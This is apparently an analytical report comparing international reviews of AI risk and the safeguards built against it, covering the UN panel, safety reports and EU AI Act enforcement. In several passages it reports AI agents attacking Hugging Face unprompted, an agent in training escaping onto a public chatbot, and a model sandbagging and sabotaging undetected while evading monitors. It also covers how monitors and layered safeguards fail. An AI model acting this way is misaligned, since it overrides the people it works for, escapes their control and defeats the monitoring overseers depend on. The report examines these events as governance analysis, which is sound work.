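In education, the strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. The UN panel reports that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected. The tutoring system reduced this harm, a much weaker result than the 127% improvement suggests. Measuring only the practice sessions would have made both systems look very successful.

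AI forecasts can trigger payments to farmers before a harvest fails. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that households given such early help eat more varied meals and skip fewer of them. The money probably explains much of this, since a family with cash can buy food whether or not AI made the forecast. Researchers would have to compare AI forecasts with other forecasts that trigger the same payments to isolate AI's contribution.

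Most of these benefits come from AI built for a single task, while most of the risks in the panel's report come from general-purpose systems. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar point about the report's case studies in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. A government therefore can't simply weigh the benefits against the risks. It could buy the eye-screening system without giving anyone a chatbot, and strict rules for chatbots need not affect the screening.

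The distinction is less clear in practice because people use chatbots rather than wait for a purpose-built tool. The UN panel reports that about one in four chatbot conversations already concerns health or wellness.

### Languages and bias

AI can also do harm by working well for some people and badly for others. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers train and test their models on a small fraction of them. The UN panel estimates that over 1,000 have enough online speakers, data and infrastructure to be meaningfully included, and it cites recent studies in which the gap between dominant and neglected languages is not narrowing.

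The report's most alarming example is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and told patients that they had received intravenous "insecticides" instead of "antibiotics". A doctor who doesn't read Tigrinya cannot spot the mistake.

Language also affects how well safeguards work. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a filter that passes its tests in English may fail in those languages. This supports the view that small and large risks have much in common. Work on neglected languages could improve fairness and also show where safeguards against weapons misuse are weak.

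AI models can also make biased decisions about individuals. A model trained on a company's past hiring decisions can learn to prefer the kind of people the company used to hire. If many employers use the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be turned down by all of them and never find out why. The UN panel says evidence of discriminatory outcomes is growing, but gives no estimate of how common they are. The three studies it cites for this are mainly about how to test for discrimination and how to judge the claims of companies that sell hiring software.

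The panel has more specific evidence on political bias. A study covering 37 countries found that language models rate countries more favourably if the state controls the media more tightly. One possible reason is that state media supply much of the text about those countries that models learn from, which could produce this bias without anyone manipulating a model.

The panel covers bias in language well but has little on bias in jobs, credit and policing. Neither review gives regulators an estimate of how often AI tools reject qualified applicants because of their sex or race.

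### Rights, privacy and children

The safety reports cover how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Human rights lawyers ask whether somebody has violated a person's rights, who is responsible and how the victim can obtain a remedy. A government could seriously violate the right to privacy by using AI to track everyone's movements, but an incident database might not record this if nobody was physically injured.

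Surveillance is one of several ways AI threatens privacy. Developers also collect personal data to train their models, which may later reproduce some of it, and users tell AI companions things they would not tell a company directly. The UN panel covers all of these threats but does not estimate how many people they affect. Its most detailed evidence is an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. The analysis helps explain how regulators apply human rights, but it does not measure how often companies break the rules.

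Privacy also conflicts with the panel's aim of having developers track how their systems behave after release, partly by sharing anonymised data on how people use them. Researchers need such data to study harms like emotional attachment to chatbots. But there is no common standard for analysing conversations without exposing the people who had them, so a badly designed study could breach their privacy.

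The panel's report gives much more attention to children than the 2026 safety report does. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, which assesses reports of abuse material, identified over 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The two figures cover different things in different places, but the gap between them suggests that most such images never reach an investigator.

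The UN panel says the number of affected children is rising alarmingly. The figure of 1.2 million is a single estimate, so it can't show a rise by itself. Africa Global Village's *‘Losing the battle’* quotes a UN official as saying that US reports of child sexual abuse material linked to generative AI rose by 1,325% between 2023 and 2024. Better detection or more awareness may explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

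AI toys that hold conversations are a newer concern. The panel worries that they could displace some of the human contact young children need, and that they collect data on children too young to consent.

The panel points out that keeping children away from AI altogether would deprive them of useful tools for learning and health care. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched an AI Child Safety Pledge, which aims to have AI systems certified as safe before they reach children. UN officials have since said that voluntary measures by companies are not enough.

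### Copyright and the environment

Developers copy books, articles and pictures to train their models. Authors and artists may lose income because a model can produce substitutes for their work without anyone paying them. Whether such copying is legal depends on the country. Developers who fear lawsuits also have a reason to keep their training data secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check for bias or leaked personal data.

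The UN panel mentions copyright only twice. It lists legal clarity on copyrighted training data among the conditions that attract private investment in infrastructure, which treats copyright as a problem for investors rather than for authors. It also asks how copyright and several other areas of law could adapt to models that change every week. The panel warns that AI summaries of the news may damage the finances of journalism, but it doesn't discuss who should pay whom. It doesn't name copyright as a subject for future briefs.

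Neither review therefore has a current section on copyright. The last edition to include one was the safety report of January 2025, so a culture minister who relied on the international reviews would have an account of the law that was almost two years old.

The UN panel names the environment in the title of a domain but has little to report on it. Training and using AI takes electricity and water, making the hardware requires minerals, and discarding it creates electronic waste. The panel says these effects are growing significantly and fall disproportionately on the global South, but it gives no figures for them. Its report has one bullet point on the environment in its findings and a short entry in its list of evidence gaps, compared with 11 pages in the 2025 safety report.

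The panel's explanation is that there are no standard methods for measuring the effects over an AI system's whole life. That justifies caution about a total, but the panel could still have given a range for electricity use alone. The 2026 safety report dropped the subject but still includes a forecast of AI's share of US electricity use.

More efficient models may not reduce total energy use, because people tend to use a service more when it gets cheaper. If each answer required half as much energy but people asked three times as many questions, total energy use would rise by 50%. The panel mentions this rebound effect but doesn't estimate its size.

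### Computing power and the divide between countries

The evidence on concentration is much better. According to the UN panel, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China hosted 15%, and the rest of the world hosted 10%. With current populations, that is about 140 times as much per person in the United States as in the rest of the world.

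These shares describe where the machines are, not who uses them. A company in Kenya can rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia. They also cover only known clusters. And computing power isn't a perfect guide to results. The United States had five times as much of it as China but produced only 1.7 times as many notable AI models in 2025 (59 to China's 35). All other countries together produced 13.

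Concentration is even greater further back in the supply chain. At several stages, a single company has 80% or more of the world market, such as ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making the chips, and NVIDIA in designing those used for AI. Such a company can charge high prices that even businesses outside the AI industry end up paying. A fire, an embargo or a political dispute at one of these stages could delay AI development everywhere.

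The market section of the 2025 safety report, as Bengio summarised it, was mainly about shared failures. The panel emphasises political power more. It warns that governments could use concentrated AI for surveillance, that firms may capture their regulators, and that countries that tax labour may lose revenue if income shifts to the owners of AI. The panel's coverage of this subject goes well beyond the material the safety report dropped.

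The global divide follows partly from this concentration, but the UN panel argues that to close it, countries need infrastructure, trained people and officials who understand the systems, as well as access to AI. A quarter of the world's population is still offline. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up, so part of the gap in expertise is between AI companies and governments everywhere.

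The divide also affects the evidence. Most economic studies of AI cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so their results may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. For example, American payroll data and Danish surveys can't show what will happen to call-centre staff in Kenya.

### Who can check the panel's independence?

The panel's press release describes its members as independent of any government, company or institution. A week later, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden disputed whether the panel had demonstrated this. They say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that readers have to take its independence on trust.

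The panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. It doesn't publish the amounts or conditions of the donations, or the interests of individual members. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They may well give honest opinions, but it is hard to call them independent of any company when one pays their salary.

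Some governments had raised doubts before the panel met. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in 2025, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. The Inquirer reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

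The American representative objected to the panel's existence rather than its methods, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although two Americans serve on it. Ukraine raised a narrower concern, saying that the Russian member helps to manage a leading state-owned bank and may have a conflict of interest. The British representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish these procedures.

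Five months later, Tucker and colleagues ask for much the same. They want the panel to publish its methods and records of its deliberations and, where members disagree, to present the competing views instead of a "smoothed" consensus. They also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clearer separation from the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, which has its own policy aims.

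The panel has good safeguards against government influence. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help draft the text answer to the panel on its content. The United Nations also says members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. No government can change the panel's text, which gives it more freedom than the IPCC, where governments approve the summary line by line.

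The panel has no comparable answer on financial and company ties, because its members' disclosures go only to UN officials and so do not help the public. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential but has a committee that reviews them. The panel could adopt either arrangement without changing its findings.

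Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for emphasising frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why, which is only partly right. Two of the panel's eight cross-cutting findings are mainly about the most capable systems, while three are about concentration and inequality. But bias and the environment get much less attention, and the panel has not published its method, so readers cannot tell whether that reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

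### The people missing from the definition

Salvaggio mainly objects to the panel's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019, the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as designed to operate with some autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed" a year later, but the panel's definition leaves it out and doesn't mention objectives.

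Salvaggio thinks this matters because governments will copy the panel's language into their policies. If a law treats AI as something that learns and acts by itself, a company can more easily present harm as the system's doing. The mistranslated medical terms in Tigrinya, for example, came from human decisions. A developer released the system without adequate testing in Tigrinya, and somebody then used it for medical information.

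The panel's defenders can quote its report, as Salvaggio himself does. The report states that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm from systems that influence people, and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. A definition also doesn't have to settle who is responsible, just as a legal definition of a car need not mention the driver because other parts of the law do.

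The older wording, which covered only human-defined objectives, could make some AI behaviour harder to describe and might even give a company an excuse for it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had given them that objective. The 2023 wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", covers such cases better. Adding that people design, train and deploy these systems would meet most of Salvaggio's objection without making the panel's definition less accurate.

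### Warning about dependence while recommending adoption

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, sees a contradiction in the panel's advice. The panel warns that a few companies control AI, but it also wants AI to spread quickly to countries that will have to get it from those companies. McNeil gives the example of a country that builds its own data centres with domestic firms. If the data centres run OpenAI's models on NVIDIA's chips and depend on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, the country has more AI but not necessarily more control over it. A proposed UN fund for AI could have the same effect if technology companies contribute computing power and models instead of money.

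The panel says that countries which rely on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over standards and safeguards, and it suggests that groups of countries pool their resources. It also points to open-weight models, which a hospital, for example, can run on its own computers.

In June 2026, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. A hospital that depended on one of them would have lost access, while a hospital running a downloaded open-weight model would have kept it. However, the second hospital would still need chips that come from very few suppliers, and open-weight models bring the misuse risks that the panel also describes.

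McNeil also complains that the panel doesn't recommend reforms to redistribute control over computing power and data, though he concedes that the UN itself cannot force such a change. His demand is unfair, because the General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy. But the panel does suggest that the fund may help, so it has favoured one kind of solution despite its mandate.

Adoption doesn't always increase dependence, and refusing AI has drawbacks too. A country that turned down the eye-screening system would protect its independence, but some patients would lose sight that screening could have saved. The contradiction is real for general-purpose models that only a few companies can build, but much weaker for small, task-specific tools that a local university could maintain. If the panel separated the two in its advice on adoption, as it does in its section on health, McNeil's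 criticism would be much less persuasive.

### Work since July

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026. According to the brief, the attack on Hugging Face combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concludes that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

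The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the definition in the 2026 safety report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack fits the brief's definition much better. Two reviews chaired or co-chaired by the same person now define the term differently, and a reader who compares them could easily think they disagree about the facts.

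The panel's tone has also varied. Its press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that, on the same day, several members warned against some AI professionals' apocalyptic rhetoric about the risks. Bengio asked people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. Another speaker, Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She may be right, but her employer would also benefit if the public were less afraid, which is a good reason to publish members' interests.

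In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed the environment and child safety first among possible subjects for briefs. It instead chose the Hugging Face attack for its first brief, which is understandable because the attack was new and governments were about to meet in New York. The panel does not appear to have published a second brief. Unless it does, a government that wants the panel's figures on AI's energy use will probably have to wait for the next annual report, which the panel plans to deliver for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

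## Safeguards: company frameworks and the EU code of practice

A review's chapter on safeguards has to explain which protections exist, whether they work, and what happens when they fail. Identifying the protections is easiest, because AI developers describe them in safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices. It is harder to establish whether the protections work, since most of the evidence comes from the companies that built them.

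### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified level of ability, the developer will apply certain safeguards before going further. The developer first describes how a model could cause severe harm (the threat model) and sets the level of ability at which that harm becomes realistic (the capability threshold). It then tests the model, adds safeguards if the model has crossed the threshold, and decides whether to continue. For example, GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI put at Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity.

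OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two threats. Criminals could use the model to attack well-protected systems, or the model could attack such systems without anyone asking it to. The second threat exists even before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

A model crosses the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also crosses the threshold if it can invent and carry out a complete attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them.

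OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in early August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by specialists, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as a well-protected browser opened a particular file. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

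OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. At first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. The company decided these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September.

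OpenAI set the threshold, organised the tests and judged the safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes some internal checks, including a safety review before a model moves to its next stage and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The people doing these checks may be careful, but they belong to an organisation that benefits from the release.

### Layers that can fail together

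Developers use several layers of safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. The chance that a harmful request gets past two layers is:

chance of getting through = p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that the first layer fails, and p₂ is the chance that the second layer also fails when the first has. OpenAI tested its models with requests written to get around their safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so p₁ fell from 41% to 8.5%. If a monitor missed a tenth of the requests that Astra did not refuse, p₂ would be 10% and 0.85% of all the requests would get through. But a trick that works on the model may also work on the monitor. If p₂ were 50%, about 4% would get through.

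Attackers can also try again. At 8.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20). At 0.85%, the chance is 16%. A refusal rate above 90% is therefore less reassuring than it sounds unless the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

Astra has weakened one of the layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and sometimes got away with sabotage.

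This makes some of the good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitoring may have missed more. Another test supports the first explanation. OpenAI set traps, based on the Hugging Face attack, that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This evidence is not conclusive either, because a model that recognised the trap would also have behaved well.

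Safeguards also have drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A review should therefore report how often a safeguard raises a false alarm as well as how often it catches a real problem.

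### A dropped pledge and several pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But leading developers are rarely far apart, so a promise to pause only with a clear lead would seldom apply.

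Developers nevertheless held back models several times after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that attack and Astra's test results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and didn't restart a large training run until 28 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks.

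OpenAI later suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first training stage of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

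These pauses show that developers sometimes give up time for safety when no law forces them to. But most were short, and each company decided when to resume. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

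A pause also doesn't guarantee that the developer has fixed the problem. OpenAI used its two weeks to isolate its training systems better, but an agent in training later gained access to a public chatbot. The company now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

Leaders of both companies now want rules that would also apply to their competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and tests, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared capability limits that a developer could exceed only after proving its safeguards were adequate, but they do not say who would enforce them. The best argument for a law over a voluntary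 framework is that common rules would remove the disadvantage a company faces when it is careful and its competitors are not.

### What EU law means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the strictest apply only to models "with systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through the many products that other companies build on one model.

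Regulators can't easily tell which models meet this definition, so the Act also uses a number. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would be just above the threshold.

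A developer can calculate the computing power before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also add models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will go from 10²⁵ operations to more than 10²⁷ in three years, and an unchanged threshold would then cover models far behind the frontier.

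OpenAI prefers to combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. Lower values are better. Perplexity is a more direct measure of ability than computing power, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

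### What the code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

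The code's procedure resembles that of a company framework. A signatory identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the process at least once before putting the model on the market. Each signatory sets its own risk levels, but must justify them and estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, an unredacted copy of its framework.

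Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks that might be systemic, using research, information about similar models, and records of serious incidents and near misses. Then it examines the nature and sources of each risk, decides which ones are systemic, and writes scenarios for them. After July 2026, for example, a developer would find it hard to justify ignoring the possibility of a group of its agents attacking another company.

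Models that never go on the market are harder to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows EU and Californian law, covers models it has deployed externally but internal ones only in some cases. One of the models in the July attack was never meant for release. OpenAI has since tightened its own rules for internal models, but it could relax them again on its own.

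### Why a list that carries duties is shorter

All four of the code's fixed risks are among the eight subjects of the 2026 safety report. The report also covers fraud and other criminal content, unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy. Some of the same people worked on both, which helps explain the overlap. Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired another, was a senior adviser to the report. The UN panel's subjects are broader still and include bias, privacy and children.

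Including a risk that turns out to be small adds only a few pages to a review. A legal duty to assess that risk would cost every developer money for every new model, and could lead to fines. The regulator must also be able to check whether a company has met that duty. A developer can test whether its model writes malicious software and can restrict who uses it, but has no test for how many graduates won't find a job because of the model.

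Some harms also come from several developers' models combined. Suppose ten companies' models each reduced the hiring of beginners by 1%, and the law required a company to act if its model caused a fall of 5%. None would have to act, although hiring would fall by about 10%. With a lower limit, all ten would have to act, but it still wouldn't be clear what any of them should do. Governments would have to deal with the loss by other means.

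A harm missing from the code's list may still fall under another rule. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to stop "nudify" apps from spreading. Copyright, which neither international review now covers properly, has its own chapter in the code. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. This puts a duty on the bank or employer using a system as well as on its developer, which partly answers Dobbe's complaint that safety rules concentrate on the technology.

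These duties largely don't cover AI's effects on jobs or dependence on AI, so no developer has to collect evidence on either. An international review is especially useful here because governments can't expect to find this information in companies' compliance reports.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

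The EU's AI Office has mainly asked questions so far. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Sources also disagree about who received them. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies had to explain their safety and security measures. Mondaq, in more detail, reports that those companies had failed to publish summaries of their training data, and that the safety questions went to an unspecified number of other developers.

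In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are harder to monitor, which OpenAI had acknowledged for Astra two months earlier. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, notes that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check them. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

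The code also covers what happens when safeguards fail. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such deadlines help only if a company notices the problem. OpenAI's staff stopped the July tests eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had begun.

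### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and monitors, and can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Even if the Commission ordered a company to withdraw an open-weight model from the EU market, people who had already downloaded it would still have the files.

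An open licence therefore doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's safety duties. The developer has to make its main decision before publication. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data and test the model with the protections removed, because an attacker would remove them. Tests on a version that still refuses harmful requests would understate the risk.

Open-weight models usually reach a given ability some time after closed ones. Estimates of this lag range from about four to 10 months, and AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for cyber capability in 2025. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so an open-weight model with similar cyber skills might appear between January and July 2027. Limits on access to Astra can't prevent that, but they give defenders some months to repair their systems.

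### Protection outside the model

Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm when other safeguards fail. The 2026 safety report covers it in about eight pages of a roughly 50-page chapter. Resilience measures include software updates, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance and hospital procedures for working without computers. These measures also protect against harm from open-weight models and from developers that ignore the rules.

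The total harm from misuse is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the average damage. Refusals and monitoring reduce the help an attacker gets from one model. Better passwords reduce the chance of success whichever model the attacker uses, and backups reduce the damage. Halving both the chance of success and the average damage would cut total harm by three quarters. Unemployment insurance similarly helps people who lose their jobs without anyone having to prove that AI was the cause.

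Building resilience is often slow and expensive, and the organisations that pay for it aren't the ones that build the models. For contagious pathogens, recovery may also come too late for many people. Treating resilience as a substitute for safeguards in the most capable models would therefore be unwise. OpenAI's plan for Astra combines the two approaches. The company restricts the model but plans to give selected defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, so that they can use it to find flaws.

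### Evidence that safeguards reduce harm

The best evidence shows that safeguards change how models behave in tests. Astra refuses more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and an attack is easier to stop when the testers already know how it happened.

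No study appears to compare real harm with and without a safety framework, a pause or the EU code. Simply comparing incidents before and after a safeguard is introduced would be misleading, because models and their use change at the same time. Suppose a developer's agents cause 10 serious incidents in one year and 20 in the next, while the number of tasks they do grows fourfold. The rate of incidents per task has halved, but the total has doubled. A safeguard could have helped lower the rate without being enough to stop the total from rising.

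Regulators and reviewers would need both figures, along with the severity of the incidents. The EU's reporting rules should give the Commission reports of some incidents, and developers know how many tasks their agents do. Developers could also run experiments on less dangerous failures, such as agents that delete the wrong files. They could switch on a new monitor for a random half of tasks, keep the old one for the rest, and count how many files users lose in each group.

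## What the reviews share, where they differ and what they leave out

None of the international reviews covers every subject in the preceding sections, and all of them leave out military AI. The table compares the two editions of the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel's report of July 2026 and the EU code of practice. "Full" means a document has a section on the subject or discusses it in similar depth. "Partial" means it gives some evidence while discussing another subject, and "none" means a passing mention at most.

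| Subject | 2025 report | 2026 report | UN report | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | full | full | full | partial |
| Fake content and fraud | full | full | partial | partial |
| Influence and manipulation | full | full | full | full |
| Cyberattacks | full | full | full | full |
| Biological and chemical weapons | full | full | partial | full |
| Reliability | full | full | partial | partial |
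| Loss of control | full | full | partial | full |
| Labour | full | full | full | partial |
| Human autonomy | none | full | full | partial |
| Bias | full | partial | partial | partial |
| Environment | full | partial | partial | partial |
| Privacy | full | none | full | partial |
| Copyright | full | none | none | full |
| Market concentration | full | none | full | partial |
| Global divide | full | partial | full | none |
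| Benefits | none | none | full | none |
| Safeguards | full | full | full | full |
| Military use | none | none | none | none |

The code in the last column sets out duties instead of assessing evidence, so "full" there means every signatory has to deal with the subject. "Partial" usually means a developer has to assess the subject only if it decides its own model might pose a systemic risk of that kind. Even "partial" is generous for jobs and human autonomy, since a developer that decides its model poses no such risk doesn't have to collect any evidence. The environment gets "partial" because developers have to record how much energy their models use.

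Some of the other marks are also debatable. For example, the UN panel's September 2026 brief covers loss of control in depth, but the July report covers it only in part.

All four documents fully cover cyberattacks, manipulation and safeguards. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups, because Yoshua Bengio chaired both safety reports, co-chairs the UN panel and chaired one of the working groups that wrote the code.

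The 2026 safety report and the UN report complement each other fairly well. Together they contain nothing substantial on copyright or military AI and only scattered evidence on bias and the environment, but every other subject in the table gets full treatment in at least one of them.

### A list compiled from 74 other lists

The subjects in the table come mostly from the reviews, so the table can't reveal a risk that all of them overlooked. A better check is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in 2024. They searched for published frameworks (documents that classify the risks of AI), copied every risk listed in them, and grouped similar entries. The database now has more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

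Slattery and colleagues sort each risk in two ways. One is by cause: whether a person or an AI system brings the harm about, whether anyone intends it, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The other is by subject, in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- human–computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI
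- socioeconomic and environmental harm
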